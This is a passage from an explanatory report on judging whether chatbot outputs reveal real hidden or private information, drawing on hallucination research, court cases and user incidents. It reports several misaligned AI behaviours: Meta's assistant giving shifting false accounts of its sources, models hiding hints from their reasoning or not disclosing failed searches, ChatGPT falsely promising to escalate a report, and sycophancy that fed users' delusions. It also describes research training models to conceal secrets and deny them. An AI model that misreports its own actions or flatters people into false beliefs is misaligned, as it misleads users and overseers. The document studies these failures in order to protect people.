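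The court also didn't have to infer from ChatGPT's answers that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, because both sides agreed that it had. Investigators of private leaks rarely have that advantage. The two sides disagreed about whether the models contained copies in the legal sense, a question of copyright law that probability calculations can't settle. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court decided that memorizing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to users were both acts of reproduction. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

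A company that finds 100 words of an internal memo in a chatbot's answer can rule out coincidence for the same reason the Munich court did. It would still have to find out how the memo reached the chatbot.

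## Confabulation, repetition and the model's own explanations

Luck can explain why an invented detail turns out to be real, but not why a chatbot invents exact details. A language model can produce a false full date or phone number as easily as a true one, partly for statistical reasons. Such details sound like knowledge because people who make things up often stay vague.

### Facts that appear only once

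In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from a rule, such as a stranger's phone number.

Suppose a model's training data contains a million statements of people's phone numbers, all of them true. Of these, 200,000 give a number that appears only once in the data, and the other 800,000 give numbers that appear more than once. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining data didn't contain that number. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the phone numbers in new text of the same kind will be missing from the training data. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and statisticians also use it to judge how many species a survey has missed.

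A model that learns in training to predict text well becomes roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things really occur. About 20% of real statements give a number that is new to the model, so it should give such statements about 20% of its probability. But it doesn't know which number belongs to which person, and each person has billions of possible wrong numbers. Any such statement it generates will almost certainly be false.

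Kalai and Vempala's simplest result turns this into a minimum error rate, where n is the number of training statements:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

In the example, the last term is 0.7 percentage points and the one before it is close to zero. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore make false statements at least 19% of the time when generating phone numbers. The result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets and assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

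The number of facts seen once is used only to estimate how many facts the model never saw. The theorem doesn't imply that the model will get Daniel Abraham's number wrong just because the number appeared on only one page. Nor does it set a minimum error rate for facts that appear repeatedly or follow from rules. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications are mentioned in several places, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

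*Innovation* (2026) notes that the guarantee weakens as the training data grows relative to the number of plausible unseen statements. It therefore works well for phone numbers but not for questions with only a few possible answers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory in experiments and found that having more facts that appeared only once in the training data led to more false statements. The size of the effect varied considerably between models and data sets, so the formula is not a sound way to calculate a commercial chatbot's error rate.

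### Why models guess

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". After a model has learned from text, developers train it further, partly to encourage such answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage these answers.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that admits it doesn't know has no chance. Across thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know. The researchers examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

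One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and declining scores zero, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure. At 50%, the expected score for answering is 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, so the model does better by declining.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. Someone who had told the model not to guess and saw only one of these answers could easily have believed it.

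Current models know much more, but many still guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests them on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, answered 79% correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9% or so.

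In November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest, or about 24% of all questions. This is a large improvement, and the newer version of the test is also harder for most models.

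For a claim about private information, the most useful figure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. For Fable 5.2 this is about 12 / 21, or 57%. The lowest rate on the current test is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Suppose each model would answer 90% of the time if it had the information. The fact that Fable answers at all then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.57, or about 1.6, in favour of its having the information. For Gemini the ratio is 0.9 / 0.04, or about 22.

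These ratios are only a rough guide, because models may guess more or less often about private matters than about law or medicine. A low rate also doesn't mean a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate (8%), and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

Confident wording is also weak evidence that a model's claim is true. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

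### True family details and an invented crime

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. On March 20, 2025, the privacy organisation noyb announced that it had filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT invented the crime but correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

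Holmen told noyb he was afraid that people would think there is "no smoke without fire". The true details increase that risk, because a reader who can confirm some facts about a man will be more inclined to believe the rest. But the family details would support the accusation only if ChatGPT were more likely to get them right when the accusation was true. It could have picked up his home town and his children from an ordinary page, or from something he had typed, and still invented the murders. In that case, the correct details would be about equally likely whether the crime was real or invented, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

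The model may have produced some of the details without a source. Suppose one invented family in five has three children, and each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. One in eight of those three-child families will have all boys, so a made-up story would match Holmen's family one time in 40. That is 5.3 bits, which is less surprising than a correctly guessed birthday. Twenty-one years is the usual maximum sentence for murder in Norway, so an invented Norwegian murderer would probably receive it, however precise the figure sounds.

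A newspaper search is much better evidence about the crime than about Holmen's home town. Norwegian papers would certainly have covered a father convicted of killing two of his children, so a search of their archives would almost certainly find such a case. noyb searched and found nothing linking Holmen's name to any murder. Newspapers would have had no reason to print his home town, so the search has little bearing on it.

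Nobody outside OpenAI knows where ChatGPT got the true details in its false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* reports that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the conversation. noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation, so outsiders can't check whether he had also mentioned his children or his town. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory feature was turned off and that other accounts produced the same story, but it hasn't published evidence of this. The Decoder tried five chatbots and couldn't reproduce the story.

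ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and noyb says the chatbot no longer accuses Holmen of murder. The change helps him but makes the original answer harder to investigate.

### One phone number, three explanations

Holmen could check the story against his own life, but Barry Smethurst had only the chatbot's explanation of where a phone number came from, and that explanation changed several times.

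When his train to Manchester didn't arrive one day in June 2025, Smethurst asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for the customer service number of the train company, TransPennine Express. It gave him the mobile number of James Gray, a stranger in Oxfordshire who worked in the property industry. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classes the incident as a malfunction that exposed personal data.

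Robert Booth described the conversation in The Guardian on June 18. When Smethurst asked about the number, the assistant told him it was fictional and belonged to nobody. When he pressed further, it said it had mistakenly taken the number from a database. He asked which database, and it then said it had not used one and had generated digits in the format of a British mobile number.

The second explanation from Meta's assistant was an apparent admission that it was reading phone numbers from a database, and the third was an equally clear statement that the match was a coincidence, so the explanation someone was left with would have depended on when they stopped.

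Meta said that it doesn't train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp or on their private conversations. It also said that Gray's number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the train company's number. Gray had published his number on his company's website.

Meta's explanation doesn't settle where the number came from. The shared digits suggest that the assistant had learned the first five digits of the train company's number and guessed the other six. It would then have had one chance in a million of producing Gray's number, but many other numbers with the same first five digits would also have reached a stranger. Alternatively, it may have memorized Gray's number and switched to it after the five shared digits, or found it through a web search.

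The number's appearance on Gray's website is some evidence that the assistant copied it, since a guessed number might not have been online at all. But models very rarely reproduce a number from one small website. The assistant's three explanations add almost no evidence.

### Why a model's account of its sources is weak evidence

Training on a document adjusts a model's weights but doesn't normally record which document caused which adjustment. If a user later asks where a number came from, the model writes a plausible answer the same way it writes any other text. The user's question also becomes part of the context, so asking "Did you get this from a database?" suggests an answer to the model.

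Researchers have compared models' explanations of their answers with the computation that produced them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

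Models also leave out influences on their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which some questions included hints to the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. If these models so often omit a hint in the question, users shouldn't expect a reliable account of a page that a model saw in training.

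A model may also be wrong about whether it searched the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task requires a web search but the search tool doesn't work. It measures how often the model's final answer doesn't disclose that the search failed. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Even for GPT-6 Astra, a log of tool calls is much stronger evidence than the model's own description of what it did.

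Models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey artificially activated the internal pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best Claude models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. But detecting a pattern that is active now is quite different from remembering which document a fact came from.

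A model's statement about where a detail came from is evidence only to the extent that the model is more likely to make it when it is true. Suppose a model would say "this was in my training data" in 70% of cases where it had memorized a detail and in 60% of cases where it had made the detail up. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.2, so the statement is only weak evidence that the detail was memorized. If the model names a web page, the investigator can open it, and any real evidence will come from what the page contains.

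### What repetition can detect

Asking a model the same question again is more informative than asking it to explain itself. If it gives three different birthdays for one person, at least two must be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a method, called semantic entropy, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) introduces it for general readers. The method works as follows:

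1. Ask the model the same question several times, with normal randomness.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Another language model usually decides this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy in bits is:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

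Grouping by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. "In May" and "the launch is planned for May" are worded differently but give the same month. The table shows possible results for ten answers about a product's launch month.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| May every time, in ten different wordings | 0 bits |
| May six times, June twice, September twice | 1.4 bits |
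| Ten different months | 3.3 bits |

The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave about 0.70, so a model's judgment of its answer is somewhat useful, but less so than comparing several answers.

The method detects only what Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulation", meaning false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random choices made in sampling. A model can also make up an answer and give it every time. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that".

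Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. Because it gave only two different answers, the semantic entropy was at most 1 bit, and a user who asked twice could easily have got the same wrong number both times.

Stable errors can have several causes. The training data may repeat a false statement, or the model may have a default answer to a whole class of questions, such as January 1 for an unknown birthday. The prompt may also lead it to the same wrong answer each time. Fernando's number could have recurred for any of these reasons.

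Each attempt has to start in a new conversation, or the model may copy its first answer. The software must also choose tokens with some randomness, because if it always takes the most probable token, the same prompt will usually produce the same text, whether or not any of it is true.

### When different models agree

Asking another company's chatbot may not get around these problems. Even if both models give the same unpublished code name, they may both have invented it, because they have learned from much of the same public text and developers often train them in similar ways.

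In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three equally tempting wrong options, we would expect 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. The mistakes of two of the best chatbots are therefore not independent.

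The same happens when a prompt allows many different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The researchers found similar convergence across a large collection of open-ended requests.

Suppose two chatbots say that a firm's secret project is called Aurora. If the second were guessing among 1,000 equally likely code names, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the first. If it had learned the real name and would certainly repeat it, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000. But if models suggest Aurora for 30% of secret projects, the ratio is only 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Ten users of the same chatbot who all report Aurora are even weaker evidence, particularly if users who got other names had no reason to post.

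Errors can carry over from one model to the next, and OpenAI tests for this. It runs new models on conversations in which users reported a factual error and checks, among other things, whether the new model makes exactly the same error. GPT-6 Astra did this significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Astra's system card.

Agreement between models is more informative when the answer is long and arbitrary. Both Gemini and ChatGPT gave out Fernando's number. It is much harder to explain why two models would produce the same nine digits than why they would both produce the name Aurora. An old web page that both had learned from, or found by searching, would explain the match. That gives some support to Linda Petrini's explanation, although the evidence that ChatGPT was involved comes from a single caller.

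### The "soul document"

In late 2025, repetition did help to identify a real document. Richard Weiss, who experiments with language models, obtained a long text from Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 that described the character and values Claude was supposed to have and included a section called "soul overview". He found the title suspiciously specific, but he knew that Claude models sometimes invented parts of their hidden instructions. Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* recounts that he at first suspected this text was invented too.

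Weiss then regenerated the answer ten times. Willison quotes his report that the only difference was a missing parenthetical remark. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025), Weiss argued that the text was "too stable to be pure inference" and too nearly verbatim to be a paraphrase.

To see why this was good evidence, suppose we generate a text twice. If the two versions have been identical so far, there is some probability that their next tokens will also match. The table shows how likely the versions are to stay identical for different lengths.

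| Chance of agreeing on each next token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in fairly free writing | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | About 1 in 10⁹⁷ |
| 95%, as in very predictable writing | 60% | 0.6% | About 1 in 10²² |
| 99.9%, as in well-memorized text | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A phone number or a code name falls in the ten-token column. Two identical answers of that length are only about 1.7 times (0.99 / 0.60) as likely if the model memorized the text as if it invented something very predictable. Invention can't realistically explain two identical answers of 1,000 tokens. The model may repeat an idea such as "Claude should be honest" in every session without having memorized anything, but it won't produce the same examples, word order and punctuation for pages unless something has fixed them.

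The calculation assumes that the software chose tokens with normal randomness and that no earlier copy of the text was in the context. It also can't show whether the text came from the weights or from hidden instructions, since a model could copy the same instructions ten times. Weiss thought the small differences between versions counted against copying, because text copied from the context should be exact. That argument is weaker than the one from length, because a model can shorten or alter its instructions. Repetition also can't show who wrote the document.

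Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples of the desired output. In a statement that Willison reproduced, she added that the versions people had extracted were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate. So even a text that recurs almost word for word may contain mistakes, and a given sentence can't be assumed to be a quotation from the original.

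Askell also said that Anthropic's staff had nicknamed the document the "soul doc", and that Claude had evidently picked this up. The odd title that had made the text look invented therefore came from the staff's own name for a real document. Outsiders couldn't have used the title beforehand as evidence that the text was real, because they didn't know about the nickname.

Anthropic published a full version as Claude's constitution on January 21, 2026. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so differences between the published constitution and the text Weiss obtained could be later edits or model errors. Long identical passages can't be explained by chance, since Weiss's text was public before Anthropic released its own.

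## From one striking output to belief in hidden model knowledge

Anthropic confirmed that the "soul document" Richard Weiss obtained from Claude was based on a real text. If Claude had then given him a date for Anthropic's next release, he might well have believed it because the model had already produced a genuine internal document. Reasoning like this can lead people to believe in hidden model knowledge, which is information that a model holds, or that they think it holds, but does not normally output.

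### The argument in four steps

The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The chatbot gave a detail that was specific and true.
2. No public source contains the detail.
3. The model therefore has access to hidden information.
4. Its other statements therefore deserve belief, even if nobody can check them.

A model can produce a true detail that has no public source without having access to hidden information. It may have guessed the detail, found it in the user's own messages or worked it out, as when it names the author of an unpublished draft.

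Sometimes a model has memorized a private text, but that is no reason to believe its other statements. Suppose a chatbot has memorized one internal memo and correctly gives a project name from it. The user then asks 100 more questions about the firm, only five of which the memo covers. For the other 95, suppose the chatbot makes up an answer 57% of the time, the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 answered wrongly on a factual test when it didn't have the right answer. A few of these guesses will be right by luck.

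| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo contains the answer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The memo doesn't contain it | 95 | 5 | 49 | 41 |
| Total | 100 | 9 | 50 | 41 |

The chatbot gets nine of 59 answers right, or 15%. A user who believed every answer because the chatbot got the project name right would be wrong most of the time.

Revealing one true secret is better evidence of other hidden knowledge when a person does it than when a model does. An employee who reveals a secret probably attends meetings and reads files that contain others. A model learned from whatever texts its developer collected, but it memorized only parts of them.

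A true detail supports other statements from the same passage. If a chatbot recites 300 words of a firm's memo exactly and then continues, the next sentence probably comes from the memo too. But if the memo doesn't mention the firm's plans for next year, the recitation gives little reason to believe what the chatbot says about them.

### Facts that models hold but don't state

Models do hold more than they state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this in three small open models. They used about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and had each model answer every question 1,000 times. Then they measured how well the model could tell right answers from wrong ones:

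K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

In one question, the researchers asked the model which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers compared each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs.

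| How the researchers scored the answers | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that the model would write the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The model's own judgment of whether the answer was true | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| A simple classifier that read the model's internal state | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Across all the questions, the internal score averaged 40% higher than the best score based on the model's visible probabilities. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama. In 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

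In those cases the researchers had to add the right answer to the list themselves, so a user who didn't already know it would not have learned it by asking. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, so the models failed to state things anyone could look up.

Larger models have a similar gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text just before it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, the models could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

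Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may often be a fact that the model can recall only with the right wording. For example, a model may have learned that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band first played there. Someone who gets a detail after twenty failed attempts may think they have uncovered a secret, when they have only found wording that helps the model recall a public fact.

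### Planted secrets and suppressed facts

Developers can also train a model to conceal information it contains. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny having it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third tailored its answers to the user's gender.

A second, smaller model was told what kind of secret to look for and then tried to discover each one. With the best methods, it identified the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. When the researchers questioned the models directly about the secret word, most of the methods did little to uncover it.

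A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no hidden knowledge. But the researchers could check every guess because they had planted these secrets themselves. If a user presses an ordinary chatbot for its secret and it produces one, the user has no way to check it like this, and the chatbot may have invented the secret to satisfy the request.

Models in public use can suppress facts too. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests but sometimes answered correctly. This suggests that the models knew facts they had learned to suppress. Those facts are public in most of the world, and the researchers got their list of correct answers from an OpenAI model.

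None of these experiments supports the stronger powers that people sometimes attribute to chatbots:

| What someone may believe the chatbot can do | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Read a company's private files | A connection to those files, or a copy of their text in its training data or context |
| Know about a meeting that took place this morning | A search result, a message or a file about the meeting, because the weights don't change as events happen |
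| Reveal a truth that a government has kept secret | A document or enough clues from which to learn it, because training on public text doesn't give a model access to sealed archives |

### Cold reading and the Barnum effect

People can also believe a chatbot has revealed something when it has said nothing specific. Fortune-tellers use a technique called cold reading, in which they start with a statement that fits almost anyone, watch the client's reaction and build on it. It works partly because of the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a general description as an accurate account of themselves.

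Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, demonstrated this with 39 psychology students. He gave them a personality test and, a week later, handed each a typed sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 on average.

Thirty-eight of the 39 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Even if an accurate test would always get this right, the statement would be only 39 / 38, or about 1.03, times as likely from such a test as from a generic sketch. Ten independent statements like this would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic, so that statement could have a ratio of up to 3.25.

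Forer also asked the students to rate the test itself. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Across the class, Forer found no significant relation between the number of statements a student accepted and their rating of the test. He warned against trusting an instrument or person because one prediction was confirmed, a lesson that Cal State Fullerton's *The Barnum Effect* summarizes as "Self-validation is no validation." Trusting a chatbot's other statements because one was true is the same mistake.

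Unlike Forer's fixed sketch, a chatbot can adapt to the user's replies, which become part of its context. Suppose it writes that someone close to the user is hiding a money problem. The user asks, "My brother?" and the chatbot agrees, adding that he is ashamed of a loan. If the brother does have a loan, the user may later remember that the chatbot identified him, although the user mentioned him first.

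The saved conversation would show who mentioned the brother first, and is better evidence than the user's memory, which may change after an embarrassment. Three weeks after Forer revealed the trick, he asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings. Sixteen of them had given the sketch a 5, and half of those remembered giving a lower number.

An investigator can test a chatbot's statements in the same way by showing them to 19 other people without saying whom they describe. If 15 of the 19 say the statements fit them too, the original user's agreement is almost no evidence that the chatbot had any information about that user.

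### Agreement and invented confirmation

Someone who suspects that a chatbot has revealed a secret will often ask it whether the secret is real. This is a poor test, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to show how an agreeable chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief. A formal model can't show how often this happens to real users.

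An ordinary user may also overrate the chatbot's agreement. Suppose a user starts at odds of 100 to 1 against a theory, and the chatbot agrees with it five times:

| | Agrees if the theory is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio after five agreements | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user assumes | 90% | 30% | 243 | 2.4 to 1 in favour |
| How the chatbot really behaves | 95% | 80% | 2.4 | 42 to 1 against |

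Even the bottom row is too generous if all five answers come from one conversation, because the chatbot's earlier agreement is in its context and makes further agreement more likely.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They labelled the messages with the help of another model. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% gave the user or their ideas grand significance. The sycophancy figure includes messages that merely summarised what the user had said, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations. The study had no matched group of ordinary users, so these percentages can't show how unusual the conversations were.

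Chatbots can also invent outside confirmation. Over nearly a month of conversations, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Adler (2025) writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that when Brooks realised this was false and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked whether that was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag.

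Adler, who read more than a million words of these transcripts, calls the promises false. Brooks had good reason to doubt ChatGPT by then, but he couldn't see inside OpenAI to check. He needed evidence from the company itself, such as a receipt, rather than another message from ChatGPT.

### People who acted on a revelation

In spring 2025, the screenwriter Micky Small was using ChatGPT to work on her scripts when it began telling her about her past lives. Small says in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), an NPR story, that she had not asked for role play. She repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT insisted that it was. She told NPR that the more it emphasised certain things, "the more it felt like, well, maybe this could be true".

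Cold reading explains only part of this, because some of what ChatGPT told Small was very specific. It said she would meet her soulmate on April 27, just before sunset, by a bench at a nature preserve. When Small went there beforehand and found no bench, ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. Nobody came, and ChatGPT briefly apologised for misleading her, then said her soulmate hadn't been ready. It gave a new time and place, a Los Angeles bookstore at 3:14 p.m. on May 24, but nobody came then either.

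Each failed meeting was strong evidence against the story, but the excuses made it seem as if the story could still be true. A user can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as failure and not letting the chatbot change it afterwards. After the bookstore, Small stopped believing and reread her conversations to find out what had happened. She later became a moderator in an online support group.

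Other users have taken their supposed discoveries to public figures. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians. He was later admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

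Some users write to journalists. The Decoder article *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested contacting journalists to people caught up in conspiracy thinking, and recommended Kashmir Hill of the New York Times by name. One person Hill wrote about, Eugene Torres, was a Manhattan accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

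If one chatbot tells many users similar stories and gives them the same reporter's name, we would expect the reporter to receive similar letters even if every story is false. A reporter who receives ten such letters might mistake them for ten independent signs of a hidden truth.

### What the evidence says about frequency

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often people come to believe a chatbot's revelations. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by the time *Sycophantic Chatbots* appeared. Its founder had heard from more than 400 people, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, updated in June 2026. The increase could be due to more cases or just more publicity. Many people with such experiences will never contact a support group, and the cases include romantic attachments and supposed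 scientific discoveries as well as revealed secrets.

Clinical evidence is also limited. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Østergaard's patient had no personal or family history of mental illness, which makes it more plausible that the chatbot contributed. But a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood anyway, and mania can lead someone to spend hours talking to a chatbot.

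In the chat logs, two of the 19 people felt a need to tell authorities, such as the media or scientific institutions, about their discoveries. The 19 were far from a random sample, because the researchers sought people who reported harm and dropped logs without signs of delusion. Even with a random sample of 19, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

### The costs of the two errors

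Someone who believes a false revelation can lose money, relationships or their health. A company that believes one may accuse an innocent employee of leaking. Dismissing a true one can leave a password in use after strangers have seen it, or let the company's logs expire before anyone reads them.

The right response depends on these costs as well as on the probability of a leak. If p is the probability that the leak is real, C the cost of a precaution and L the loss it would prevent, the precaution is worth taking when:

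p > C / L

Suppose a chatbot produces what looks like a password for a firm's server. Changing the password costs $200 and would prevent a $100,000 loss if the leak is real. The firm should change it if the probability of a leak is above 0.2%, even though the chatbot probably made the password up. But if firing an innocent person is nine times as bad as keeping a guilty one, the firm should be at least 90% sure of a suspected leaker's guilt before firing them.

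A real leak is easy to dismiss because "hallucination" can explain almost any output. IAPP's *Researchers claim they found personal information using AI* reports that Rui Zhu, a doctoral student, said he obtained the email addresses of more than 30 New York Times employees from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Addresses in the newspaper's usual format could have been guesses, but correct addresses that didn't follow it would be hard to dismiss.

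A real leak may not contain the secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared in any story, but with the secret "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When a second model was shown two stories and asked which one went with a given word, it was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

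When the researchers told models to avoid every association with the secret word, most of the models' stories strayed so far from it that the second model did worse than chance. Reversing its choices would often have given the right answer. Short jokes revealed nothing about the word, partly because the models told the same few jokes whatever it was.

Suppose a company's hidden instructions tell its chatbot not to mention that the firm is short of money, and a customer notices that the chatbot keeps writing about bankruptcy. This may be a real leak, but bankruptcy is also a common subject. In the story experiment, a choice that was right 79% of the time had a likelihood ratio of only 0.79 / 0.21, or about 3.8. The company could test the suspicion by removing that instruction and measuring whether the chatbot writes about bankruptcy less often.

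### Replying to a claimant

Suppose an employee reports that a chatbot correctly named her firm's secret project and also said that the firm would close her office in March. A fair reply would:

- confirm that the project name is correct, if it is;
- tell her which explanations the investigator has checked and which remain, such as a web search or a connected drive;
- treat the office closure as a separate claim that the project name doesn't support;
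- ask for the whole conversation, with its date and settings;
- tell her what result would change the investigator's mind, and let her propose a test too.

The reply should not call her deluded. Moore and colleagues quote a psychiatric manual that defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. Someone who asks for a test and would accept a negative result does not fit that definition, and she may be right about the leak.

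If the user has stopped sleeping, is cutting off their family or plans to do something dangerous, getting help from a doctor or someone they trust matters more than finding the source of the detail. CBS News also passes on advice to reset the chatbot's memory, which makes its answers less personal. Before doing so, the user should save the conversation and stored memories, because an investigator may need them.

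### When a sceptic should change sides

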